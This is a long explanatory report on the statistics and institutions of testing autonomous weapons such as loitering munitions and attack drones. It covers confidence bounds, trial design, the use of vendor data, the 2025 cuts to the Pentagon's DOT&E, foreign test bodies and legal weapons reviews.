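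A buyer can also accept less confidence. At 80 per cent confidence, a claimed success rate of 90 per cent needs 16 straight successes instead of 29. The lower confidence may be reasonable for a cheap drone that soldiers will launch in pairs, but it is hard to justify for a stop command.

The Department of Defense recommends sequential testing, in which testers use each result to help decide what to test next. In the version that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, testers update a score after every flight to show how many times more likely the results are at a good success rate than at a bad one. Suppose the good rate is 95 per cent and the bad rate is 90. The score starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.95/0.90, and each failure halves it. The testers accept the munition when the score reaches 16 and reject it when the score falls below 0.21. They would reject a munition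 that fails three times in the first 12 flights, and accept one that never fails after 52. The trial takes about 115 flights on average if the true rate is 95 per cent and 65 if it is 90, compared with 180 for a fixed test with similar risks. The testers have to set the limits beforehand, because stopping whenever they like the score raises the buyer's risk of accepting a bad munition.

Measurements usually carry more information than a count of passes and failures. Suppose the testers time how long the munition takes to start climbing after it loses its target, and ten flights average 0.6 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.1. If response times follow a bell curve, these flights support the claim that 99 per cent of climbs start within one second. A count of ten passes would support a claim of only 74 per cent. The higher figure depends entirely on the bell curve assumption, though. If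 the software occasionally freezes for five seconds, ten flights are unlikely to reveal it.

### Eighty-one combinations of conditions

A success rate applies only to the mix of conditions the testers flew in. Four factors with three settings each make 81 combinations, and 29 flights in each would take 2,349 munitions. Real missions vary in far more than four ways. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, background objects, enemy actions and friendly forces.

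Flying all 29 missions in one combination of conditions shows how much the munition's performance varies under those conditions, but little about how it performs in others. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that with machine learning, results may not carry over even to similar conditions.

If the testers draw the conditions at random, in the proportions they expect in war, 29 successes support a claim about the average mission, but there may still be a condition in which the munition never works. Suppose it fails every time in night drizzle among hedgerows, which accounts for 5 per cent of missions, and succeeds everywhere else. There is a 23 per cent chance that none of the 29 flights takes place in that condition and the munition passes with a perfect score.

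Combinatorial testing produces a list of flights called a covering array. For four factors with three settings each, nine flights cover every pair of settings.

| Flight | Light | Weather | Ground | Vehicle speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Day | Clear | Open | Parked |
| 2 | Day | Drizzle | Hedgerows | 20 km/h |
| 3 | Day | Strong wind | Wood edge | 40 km/h |
| 4 | Dusk | Clear | Hedgerows | 40 km/h |
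| 5 | Dusk | Drizzle | Wood edge | Parked |
| 6 | Dusk | Strong wind | Open | 20 km/h |
| 7 | Night | Clear | Wood edge | 20 km/h |
| 8 | Night | Drizzle | Open | 40 km/h |
| 9 | Night | Strong wind | Hedgerows | Parked |

Flight 2 covers drizzle among hedgerows by day, but no flight in the table covers it at night, because nine flights include only a third of the possible combinations of any three factors. A list of 27 flights would include them all. Either list is good for finding faults that occur every time, but flying each condition only once could easily miss a fault that appears in one flight out of five.

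To estimate success rates, testers use a designed experiment, choosing conditions so that each flight provides information about several factors. Repeating a nine-flight design four times takes 36 flights and gives 12 at each setting of every factor. If testers changed one factor at a time from a standard condition, they would need 108 flights to get 12 at each setting.

The designed experiment needs fewer flights because it adds an assumption. The testers assume that each setting multiplies the odds of success by a fixed amount, so drizzle lowers them by the same proportion at noon as at midnight. They then estimate only nine numbers, one for the standard condition and two for each of the four factors, instead of 81 separate success rates.

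If the assumption is wrong, the testers may blame the wrong cause. If flight 2 fails, the failure counts equally against daylight, drizzle, hedgerows and a speed of 20 km/h. To find the actual cause, they have to fly the same mission again and change one factor at a time. Allowing for every interaction between two factors raises the number of unknowns from nine to 33, and the testers can't separate them using only the nine conditions in the table.

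The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) requires programmes to base their test strategies on scientific methods such as statistical inference, and to quantify the risk to soldiers and operations where possible. However, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still lists too little coverage of the operational environment, including arctic and tropical conditions, among the office's usual reservations when it approves test documents.

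### Thirty flights in three days

All these calculations treat each flight as independent evidence. But ten flights on the same afternoon share the weather, the crew, the target vehicles and the angle of the sun, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If the software works well in that afternoon's light, the tenth hit adds little evidence beyond the first.

When flights on the same day tend to give similar results, a rough correction from survey statistics is to divide the number of flights by 1 + (m − 1)r. Here m is the number of flights a day and r measures how similar same-day results are, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical). Suppose a munition succeeds in all 30 flights over three days, ten a day, and r is 0.3. The 30 flights are then equivalent to about eight independent ones, and the lower confidence bound on its success rate drops from 90 per cent to 69 per cent.

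The testers can't calculate r from a trial without failures, because every day has the same success rate. It is safer to spread the flights over many days, places, crews and production batches, and to vary the conditions in a random order. If they fly every daylight mission in the first week and every night mission in the second, they won't know whether darkness or a change in the weather caused a fall in the success rate.

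The US company Shield AI announced in 2025 that its V-BAT drone had scored 100 per cent on every key measure in a Coast Guard operational test. The test involved four days of flights from one ship, according to ASDNews' *Shield AI's New V-BAT Passes Operational Evaluation with USCG* (2025). It therefore covered only one ship and at most four days of weather, regardless of how many flights the drone made.

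### What simulation can add

A simulator can fly the munition in all 81 combinations overnight. If the munition succeeds in 9,000 of 10,000 randomly varied missions, the lower confidence bound on its success rate is 89.5 per cent. But this bound applies only to the simulated munition. If the simulator is wrong, another million missions will narrow the margin without correcting the error. Some simulators also return the same result whenever the starting conditions are the same, so repeating a mission adds no information.

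The Department of Defense recommends alternating between large batches of simulations, such as a boundary search, and a few real flights. If the results disagree, testers look for the error in the simulator, correct it and run the batch again. Flights provide little new evidence in conditions where the munition is already known to fail or to succeed easily.

Testing a munition near its limits is an efficient way to learn about it, but testers can't report the raw success rate as the one soldiers should expect. A munition that hits in half of these flights might hit in 95 per cent of ordinary missions. To estimate the expected rate, testers have to weight the results by how often each condition occurs in war, or reserve a separate set of flights for typical missions.

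Testers need to check a simulator against live flights, and to record its predictions before they fly. A few flights can show that a simulator is wrong much more easily than they can confirm that it is accurate. Suppose it predicts that a munition will succeed in 90 per cent of flights among hedgerows. If the munition succeeds in only six flights out of ten, the prediction is probably wrong, since a true rate of 90 per cent would produce six or fewer successes only about 1 per cent of the time. Eight successes would fit the prediction, but they would also fit a true rate of 50 per cent.

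Testers can learn more by comparing measurements, such as the distance at which the software first detects the tank. The Department of Defense advises them to compare the spread of the results as well as the average. A simulator might predict the right average distance but fail to reproduce the occasional flight in which the software detects the tank far too late. The department also recommends government-owned simulators that are independent of the developer and, where practical, run the same software as the real system.

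Programmes don't always pay to check their simulations. In the 2025 financial year, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one master plan because they lacked the resources for these checks. Even for US missile defence, where live tests against a large attack are impractical, DOT&E lists the lack of an adequate, officially accepted set of simulations with well-understood limits among its top five challenges.

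### Adding the vendor's results

Government testers usually already have results from the vendor's flights, laboratory tests and simulations, and it seems wasteful to ignore them all. Testers can include this evidence by using Bayesian statistics. They begin with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible success rate before the trial, and then update those probabilities with each new result. The Department of Defense lists Bayesian methods among its recommended techniques, and *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* describes using them to combine tests and models that differ in realism.

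Bayesian analysis alone saves hardly any flights. If testers start by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, they need 28 straight successes to be 95 per cent sure that the rate is above 90 per cent, compared with 29 under the classical method. Larger savings require a more informative prior, and the information for it often comes from the vendor.

Suppose government testers record six hits in ten flights, and the vendor has reported 38 hits in 40. If all hit rates are considered equally likely at the start, the government's flights alone give an average estimate of 58 per cent. Adding the vendor's 40 flights at full weight raises the estimate to 87 per cent. The vendor supplied four-fifths of the flights, so its data dominate the estimate and nearly hide the poor result of the government trial.

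The testers might reasonably count each vendor flight as a quarter of a flight, because the vendor chose easier conditions. The estimate is then 75 per cent. The testers can't derive the right weight mathematically, and a programme manager who needs a higher number can argue for a half. The estimate also depends on which flights are included. In the earlier example, a vendor got its 38 out of 40 by leaving out 20 launches. If the testers count those launches as failures, the full-weight estimate falls from 87 per cent to about 62.

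Ignoring the vendor's data can also leave testers with too little evidence. If each missile costs millions, the government may never fire 29 of them, and earlier firings may be the only evidence about some conditions. DOT&E plans to use more contractor data in its assessments as part of the Pentagon's push for faster purchases. To keep that data from determining the result, testers can fix its weight before the government flights begin and publish the results at several weights, including zero. If a claim passes only when the vendor's flights count in full, the buyer is still mostly trusting the vendor. A large gap between the vendor's and the government's results is also a reason to stop combining them and find out why they differ.

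### Harms too rare to appear in a trial

If the munition completes 300 trials without attacking a wrong target, the result supports only a claim that its wrong-target rate is below about 1 per cent. Process Excellence Network, a trade site for quality managers, gives the same figure as a rule of thumb for factory tests. An army that launched 10,000 munitions could attack up to 100 wrong targets without contradicting the trial result. A single wrong-target attack in the 300 trials would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6 per cent.

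To support an error rate below one in 1,000, the testers need 2,995 trials without an error. For a rate below one in 10,000, they need 29,956. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. They calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that they were no deadlier than American drivers.

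Some of the 300 trials may not count. If a bus was in the search area in only 30 of them, the munition had 30 chances to attack a bus, and the trials support a claim that it attacks one in fewer than about 10 per cent of searches with a bus nearby. A report should therefore give both the number of flights and the number of times the munition encountered each kind of protected object.

Testers can sometimes set a limit on wrong attacks with fewer trials by testing two safeguards separately. If the munition marks no wrong object in 299 searches, it probably does so in fewer than 1 per cent of searches. If operators reject all 29 false marks in a test, they probably miss fewer than 10 per cent. Multiplying these two limits gives a combined limit of one wrong attack in 1,000 searches after 328 trials instead of 2,995.

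The multiplication has two weaknesses. Each limit has its own 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the guaranteed confidence in both together is only 90 per cent. The multiplication is also valid only if operators reject the software's real mistakes as often as they rejected the false marks in the test. A tractor that the software misidentifies as a tank may also look like a tank to the soldier viewing the same picture, and the munition will then attack more wrong targets than the calculation allows. The false marks in the operator test should therefore come from mistakes the software has actually made.

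Testers may need fewer trials for hazards that a runtime monitor can detect, because the Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence about the main software when a validated monitor will step in. A simple monitor can't recognise a wrong target, so a buyer may have to accept that no affordable trial will establish a very low rate of wrong targets, and limit where soldiers use the munition.

### Sample sizes in published tests

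Public reports of live weapon tests often describe far fewer trials than these calculations require. FlightGlobal reports that the US Navy's AARGM-ER, a missile that homes in on radars, succeeded in one of three tests in the 2025 financial year. That result is compatible with any true success rate from about 2 to 86 per cent.

The HX-2, an attack drone made by the German company Helsing, reached its target in five of 14 deployments in Ukraine, according to data reported by Europarabct. Helsing replied that so few flights could not support a conclusion, and cited hit rates near 100 per cent in other trials. The company is right that 14 deployments can't establish the drone's exact success rate, which could lie between 15 and 61 per cent. But they are enough to rule out a rate near 100 per cent in those conditions, provided the deployments were independent and the data are accurate.

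In a later exercise in Lithuania, the drones hit 15 of 17 targets, according to Razomua's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. That result supports a hit rate of at least 67 per cent, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the difference from the results in Ukraine. The drones may have faced less jamming, run newer software or had their hits counted differently.

Some official statements omit the number of trials. In November 2026 the German armed forces announced that the HX-2 and the Virtus had passed tests with live warheads, meant to show that they hit their targets reliably. The announcement, in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), doesn't give the number of shots or hits. DroneXL (2026) had earlier reported that Germany's top general, Carsten Breuer, cited hit probabilities above 90 per cent after an evaluation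 in December 2025. To support that figure at 95 per cent confidence, a drone would have needed at least 29 straight hits.

The Pentagon's own testing office, DOT&E, also runs short of data. Ten of the 28 system evaluations it published in the 2025 financial year lacked enough data to fully assess whether the system was effective, suitable for its users or able to survive attack. It judged testing fully adequate in 16 of the 26 cases where it assessed adequacy.

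Outsiders may find it harder to check such numbers in future. POGO, a watchdog group, says the Pentagon removed public links to DOT&E's annual reports, citing operational security. POGO has posted its own copies. Two members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, have asked the defence secretary to justify classifying DOT&E weapons reports that used to be unclassified, according to Defense Daily.

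## Who runs the tests and how independent they are

In the invented trial, the loitering munition scored 90 per cent or 35 per cent, depending on whether the operator's screen taps counted as interventions. Testers have to make dozens of rulings like this before anyone can calculate a confidence bound. A tester has a reason to prefer the higher score if their employer sells the munition or their commander has promised it to a brigade by spring.

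Independence is a matter of degree. A buyer can judge a test body by five marks:

- **Budget.** If the programme under test pays for the flights, it can cut them when money runs short.
- **Appointment.** Whoever chooses and dismisses the head of a test body can influence it.
- **Raw data.** Testers who receive only a summary can't check which flights the vendor left out.
- **Power to delay fielding.** A report that arrives after soldiers have the weapon changes little.
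- **Right to publish.** An office that nobody hears from is easy to ignore.

Independent testers who keep their distance from the designers may find a fault only after the factory has started production. They can reduce this problem by advising designers early, provided that people outside the programme still score the final trial.

### The American test bodies

| Body | Budget | Appointment of its head | Raw data | Power to delay fielding | Right to publish |
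| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor's test team | Vendor | Vendor | Full access | None over the government | Whatever the vendor allows |
| Developmental testers | Mostly the programme office | Military service or Pentagon research office | Depends on the contract | Can advise against going ahead | Rarely publish |
| Operational test agencies | Military service, though programmes pay for many trials | Military service | Depends on the contract | A bad report can hold up a decision, but the service decides | Their results mostly reach the public through DOT&E |
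| DOT&E | Its own line in the defence budget | President, with Senate approval | Legal right to the department's records | Major programmes must wait for its report before full-rate production | Must give Congress an unclassified annual report |

Developmental testers work closely with vendors to find faults early. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, OUSD(R&E), monitors the riskier programmes. It says it considers engaging with programmes that have unresolved high technical risks, among others.

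The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each have an operational test agency that answers to the service's leaders. A programme manager therefore can't order the agency to change a score, but the leaders who receive its report usually want the weapon too. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Biden, doubted that the Air Force's agency would have "the clout" to get problems fixed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025).

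Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to provide a judgement from outside the services. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* traces the law to failures such as the M16 rifle, which jammed in combat, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties in 1986. Air Force colonel James Burton had struggled for years to persuade the Army to fire real anti-tank weapons at a Bradley armoured vehicle carrying its normal fuel and ammunition.

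DOT&E seldom runs weapons trials itself. Its action officers, each responsible for particular weapons, review the test plans, confirm that the tests took place and evaluate the results. The law bars manufacturers from taking part in operational tests, which excludes engineers who might step in out of habit to correct a drone. The Pentagon can buy only a limited number of a major weapon, often 10 per cent of the planned total, until DOT&E has reported to Congress. But DOT&E has no veto, so the defence secretary can go ahead despite a report of serious deficiencies, as happened with the F-35 fighter.

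### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered DOT&E to stop any work that was redundant or not required by law. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found unnecessary functions that were slowing the delivery of the best weapons to troops. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, put its senior executives on leave and ended contractor support within seven days. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

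Hegseth also put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge of DOT&E. Quade was still performing the director's duties without Senate confirmation when DOT&E published its annual report in March 2026.

Published figures for the staff cut differ, mostly because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian and military staff | 94 (82 civilian, 12 military) | 45 or 46 |
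| Authorised civilian posts, including vacancies | 126 | 30 |
| Filled civilian posts | 106 | 30 |
| Civilian posts in GAO's breakdown by unit | 89 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |

*Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (Military Times, 2025) gives the figure of 94, and *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) gives both 126 and 106. On these counts, DOT&E lost about half its total staff, or 76 per cent of its authorised civilian posts.

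Hegseth's order limited DOT&E to 45 civilian and military staff if the one senior executive it allowed is among the 30 civilians, or 46 if that person is extra, as both Military Times and Air & Space Forces Magazine assumed. By January 2026, DOT&E had 45 civilian posts, which was a partial recovery because the 45 in the original order included military staff.

Unlike the count of 106, the count of 82 may have left out some civilians who worked at DOT&E but were employed by the military services. GAO's breakdown by unit omits 37 of the 126 authorised posts. These posts may have belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished, one of which handled emerging technologies, according to Military Times (2026).

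These figures exclude contractors, who numbered between 100 and 200, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Many worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation that also stored the Pentagon's test data. GAO found that DOT&E lost access to those data for about two months after Hegseth stopped the institute's contract. The law entitled DOT&E to the data, but its access depended on a contract that the defence secretary could end within a week.

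The cuts fell unevenly. By January 2026, the cyber unit had nine of its ten civilian posts, while the unit for land warfare had five of its 19, according to GAO. Action officers told GAO that they had been given more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They also reported a shortage of electronic warfare expertise, which DOT&E needs to judge a vendor's claim that its drone resists jamming.

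### Programmes that left the oversight list

DOT&E supervises the testing of every weapon on its oversight list. The list held between 237 and 266 programmes in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, then fell to 173 at the end of September 2025.

The list had been even shorter that summer. On 5 August DOT&E told Senator Elizabeth Warren that it had 251 programmes. Two days later DOT&E posted a new list with 94 programmes removed, according to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025). POGO counted 152 programmes still marked for operational testing, 99 fewer than before. Both counts can be right if five programmes stayed on the list for live-fire testing alone, as the Army's new XM7 rifle did.

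Some removals were reasonable. DOT&E told GAO that some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and that others no longer needed its oversight. For example, it dropped the GBU-57, a very large bunker-busting bomb, after the Air Force used 14 of them against Iranian nuclear sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* quotes DOT&E's finding that the bombs "functioned as intended". Fourteen successes in 14 attempts support a success rate of at least 81 per cent.

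DOT&E found that the XM7 rifle, with its electronic sight, had a low probability of completing one 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure.

In their *Follow Up Letter to the Department of Defense on Weapons Testing* (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected to the removal of several missile-warning programmes and a new Army aircraft, the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, from DOT&E oversight. DOT&E had restored full oversight of the aircraft by February 2026. The lawmakers also cited press reports that Hegseth had cut the office because it planned to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project, but they offered no direct evidence of that motive. DOT&E had told Warren that it would work out the appropriate level of oversight for Golden Dome with others involved.

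The largest gap in independent oversight is in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route. In February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on DOT&E's oversight list, although Congress had given DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The other 95 or so may still go through a service's own tests, and some may be too small to need more. But the law that defines DOT&E's duties doesn't explicitly mention the middle tier, so a service using this route may avoid outside scrutiny. GAO has asked Congress to consider requiring oversight of these efforts.

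Congress has tried to protect DOT&E. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. A separate spending law gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026.

### The argument over speed

Hegseth argues that slow purchasing also puts soldiers at risk. In a November 2025 speech he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was willing to buy more products that might disappoint if soldiers spent less time waiting with obsolete ones. The argument is strongest for cheap drones, whose software and radios may change every few months, so an operational test that takes a year to plan and report may cover a version that is no longer sold.

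The department also sees duplication, because the services already have their own testers. It said the reorganisation would return DOT&E to its original role as an overseer and give the services "greater trust". Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was useful but burdensome, that its scope had grown over the years, and that scaling it back "might make some sense". In fiscal 2025 DOT&E approved 87 test plans and rejected one. Its reviews may rarely have changed much, or programmes may have improved their plans because they expected a review.

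Critics reply that the services can't be the only judges of weapons they want to buy. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist at DOT&E, summed up the incentive as "No testers, no failures." LaPlante argued that DOT&E's reports keep people honest because Congress and the press read them. The office's specialists also help the services design trials to learn the most from a few expensive flights, and the services may struggle to replace that expertise.

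DOT&E's recent results support the critics' view that weapons need this scrutiny, because they show that many weapons reach operational testing with serious problems. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E found that only four of the 11 systems it could judge were fully effective and three of 13 were fully suitable for their users. Over the previous nine years, about half had passed each test. Eleven systems are too few to show that weapons are getting worse, since an effectiveness result this low would occur by chance about one time in five.

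GAO found a greater risk that soldiers will receive weapons with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the cuts to the testing office are harmless, because the cuts are recent and a smaller office will document fewer faults.

Hegseth's argument works best for faults that soldiers will notice quickly and survive, such as a drone's short battery life. It works much less well for rare faults, such as a stop command that fails once in 500 uses or software that occasionally attacks a tractor, because the first sign of the fault may be someone's death.

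The public is also less able to follow this argument. In July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to annual reports going back 25 years, and POGO found that readers now need a government access card to open the link to the current oversight list. POGO argues that the removal breaks laws requiring the Pentagon to publish unclassified reports. In an August letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), Warren and Norcross asked for the reports to be restored and for the analysis behind the cuts.

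### What the testers lack for autonomous systems

DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2025 has chapters on a few uncrewed aircraft, including the Army's air-launched drones and the Navy's MQ-25 tanker. It has none on two of the most ambitious programmes: the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, and the Navy's large uncrewed submarine, Orca. The summary groups results by effectiveness, suitability and survivability, so it doesn't show how autonomous systems performed as a group. DOT&E also sent the Senate a report on testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

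In the *Test and Evaluation Resources* chapter of its annual report, DOT&E asks for safe areas where several uncrewed systems can operate together, with reserved radio frequencies, instruments and up-to-date stand-ins for enemy drones. Without these resources, a vendor's claim about a swarm may rest on tests of one drone at a time.

Ranges also need more transmitters of more types to imitate modern enemy radars and jammers. If a range has only three jammers of an old design, passing a test there shows only that a munition resists those three. DOT&E also wants more dummy air defence vehicles with realistic coatings, camouflage and decoys. An image-recognition system might easily find a bare steel target in the desert but miss a real vehicle under a net.

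Some of this work could move to simulated ranges, which DOT&E recommends for running an autonomous system's actual software and hardware under realistic conditions. But it warns that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can produce validated models of them, so a simulator may accurately represent a threat that is already out of date.

Range safety rules can also waste time. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test safety policies to autonomous systems, because a crash endangers fewer people when nobody is on board. People near the range still need protection, especially from a system that might leave its search area.

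DOT&E also needs staff who can integrate software and analyse large amounts of data. It plans to study which skills it lost in the recent workforce cuts. Developmental testers have similar difficulties. OUSD(R&E)'s *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as still emerging.

### New buyers of autonomous systems

While its main test office was shrinking, the Pentagon set up powerful new organisations to buy and use drones. On 1 July 2026 it created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports to the deputy defence secretary, according to Seapower Magazine's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). Collins (2026) reported in *Pentagon Establishes New Drone Portfolio Manager Role* that the manager oversees the development and purchase of both drones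 and defences against them. Scanlon (2026) described the change as a transfer of power away from the military services in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*.

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The planners were to discuss its purchasing powers with Congress by the end of 2026. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth can delegate some of his existing powers.

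None of the deadlines Vincent reported is for choosing an independent tester. The services' operational test agencies could test what the new organisations buy, but they answer to service leaders who will have less say over the purchases. DOT&E can add any important weapon to its oversight list, and a Senate bill would widen its duties, but many drone purchases cost far less than the major programmes it has to oversee. The Pentagon has also been studying a pilot test team inside the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology. The team might work quickly, but it would be part of the organisation making the purchases.

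A single drone buyer could still improve testing. At present, the Army and the Marine Corps may each test the same drone and keep separate results. A single buyer could set common scoring rules, require flight logs in every contract and report each fault to every unit that owns the drone. The results would be independent only if the officials who score the trials answered to someone other than the portfolio manager, whose success depends on rapid delivery.

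### Test bodies in other countries

Britain has no equivalent of DOT&E. The Ministry of Defence owns major test ranges, but QinetiQ, a company listed on the London Stock Exchange, has run many of them since 2003 under a long-term contract. QinetiQ has no stake in most of the weapons it tests, but it also sells robots and target drones, so the ministry has to manage possible conflicts of interest. The government also has its own laboratory, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and the armed forces have trials units.

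The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, makes the teams that develop or buy a system responsible for showing that it works safely. Each main defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. This makes it clear who is accountable, but the officer still belongs to the organisation that wants the product. Britain has stronger outside control over aviation safety. After the Nimrod inquiry, it set up the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates military flying separately from the purchasing programmes. The regulator can examine whether a drone is safe to fly, but not whether the drone detects tanks as often as the vendor claims.

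British trials of the Ajax armoured vehicle show why access to senior officials matters. Noise and vibration harmed soldiers during the trials. A 2023 review by the barrister Clive Sheldon found that staff had been reluctant or unable to raise serious problems with senior leaders in good time.

Germany's government testers have good facilities, but they belong to the purchasing organisation. The armed forces' procurement office in Koblenz, BAAINBw, oversees technical centres that include a weapons range at Meppen and an aircraft test centre at Manching. These centres are independent of vendors but less independent of the officials who chose the product and want to deliver it on time. The federal audit office, whose members have judicial independence under the constitution, can criticise a purchase publicly but doesn't run weapon trials.

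France's defence procurement agency, the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), both manages weapons programmes and runs test centres for aircraft, missiles, ships and land equipment. The DGA checks whether a product meets its specification, and expert centres in the army, navy and air force then try it in realistic use. Because the DGA writes the requirement, pays for development and runs the technical tests, its engineers can obtain detailed information from the vendor, but a failed trial also reflects badly on the agency.

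In 2025 Brave1, Ukraine's government technology organisation, opened a scheme through which foreign companies send products for trials under combat conditions. The company trains Ukrainian users remotely and receives a report on the results. Ukrainian units can also earn points for strikes they confirm on video and exchange them for drones they choose. Soldiers have a strong reason to reject drones that don't work, but the video evidence records successful strikes much better than failed launches, and an allied buyer may never see the report sent to the company.

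NATO has no office that certifies autonomy claims for its members. Its innovation accelerator, DIANA, gives companies access to a network of test centres, and a long-standing NATO standard lets members accept each other's quality checks at factories. DOT&E manages the International Test and Evaluation Program, which lets countries use each other's ranges. Countries with little money for testing can gain a lot from these schemes, but they still have to decide whether an ally's trial covered their own terrain, enemy and rules for using the weapon.

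### Fly-offs run by the buyer

The US Drone Dominance programme tests small attack drones through contests called Gauntlets. The Pentagon planned four rounds worth about $1.1 billion in total, with larger orders and lower prices in each round. In the first, which began at Fort Benning in Georgia in February 2026, military operators rather than the vendors' pilots flew the drones.

That choice removes a main source of hidden help. Repeated rounds also give companies a reason to fix faults and return. The buyer controls the budget, rules and data, so vendors have little influence over the score. But officials who have promised to order thousands of drones need some entrants to succeed.

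A good score in a drone contest is weak evidence of autonomy unless the rules measure autonomy. Many small attack drones depend on a pilot who steers through a video link. Suppose one drone hits eight targets out of ten because a skilled soldier flies it all the way, while another hits eight out of ten after a soldier only marks the target. Both get the same score, although the second drone requires much less operator training and may keep working when a jammer cuts the link.

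Small differences in rank can also come from luck. If one drone has a true hit rate of 80 per cent and another has 70 per cent, and each makes ten independent attacks, the worse drone will score higher about 22 per cent of the time and tie another 18 per cent of the time. A fly-off with ten attacks per drone can quickly eliminate one that hardly ever works, but it can't reliably separate two good ones.

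A 2004 desert race for driverless vehicles, held by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, shows how to measure autonomy directly. DARPA gave the teams the route only two hours before the start and banned human control during the race, so any distance a vehicle covered was distance it drove itself. The best vehicle covered about seven miles of a 142-mile course. The next year, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course.

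A drone contest could apply a similar rule to functions that a vendor says its product performs on its own. Officials could use the munition testers' command filter to block steering commands after the operator marks a target, and publish the hit rate for those flights separately.

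## Legal weapons review and senior approval

Test results also go to government lawyers, who decide whether soldiers may lawfully use the weapon. In the United States, some autonomous weapons then need approval from senior Pentagon officials. Neither group normally runs its own trials, so both depend on what the vendor and the test team tell them.

### The duty to review a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, applies to any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this a weapons review. A weapon counts as new if it is new to the state buying it, even if another army has used it for years.

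More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including the United Kingdom, Australia, France, Germany, Russia, China and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not. Only a minority of member states are known to have a regular review procedure, and none has to publish its findings.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, yet it has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974, three years before the protocol existed. Other treaties and customary law forbid it to use certain weapons, so before buying a weapon it needs to know whether its soldiers could lawfully use it. The Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons requires these reviews whenever a military service intends to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. A semi-autonomous drone therefore needs a legal review even if it does not need approval from senior officials.

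In its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) advises buyers not to rely on the manufacturer's legal opinion. An exporting state's review isn't enough either, because the buying state may have joined different treaties or plan to use the weapon differently.

### Reviewing the loitering munition

Suppose an army lawyer reviews the loitering munition from the invented trial, in the setting where it attacks a marked vehicle unless the operator rejects the target within 20 seconds.

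| Step | Facts from the vendor | Facts from the army and its testers | What the lawyer can't conclude without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describe the weapon and its use | Warhead, sensors, operating modes, software version | Planned missions, the operator's role, the version tested | Which weapon the review covers |
| Check general prohibitions | Warhead materials and design | Blast and fragment data from live-fire tests | Whether the warhead causes needless suffering |
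| Judge whether it can distinguish targets | Error rates for each kind of object | Wrong marks near civilian vehicles; how many of them operators reject | Whether the army can direct it at lawful targets in the planned areas |
| Judge whether its effects are predictable | Flight limits; behaviour after faults | Boundary crossings, failed stop commands, unexploded warheads | Whether the army can confine an attack to a place and time |
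| Set conditions and restrictions | Limits the vendor recommends | Conditions in which testers gathered enough data | Where and how soldiers may use it |

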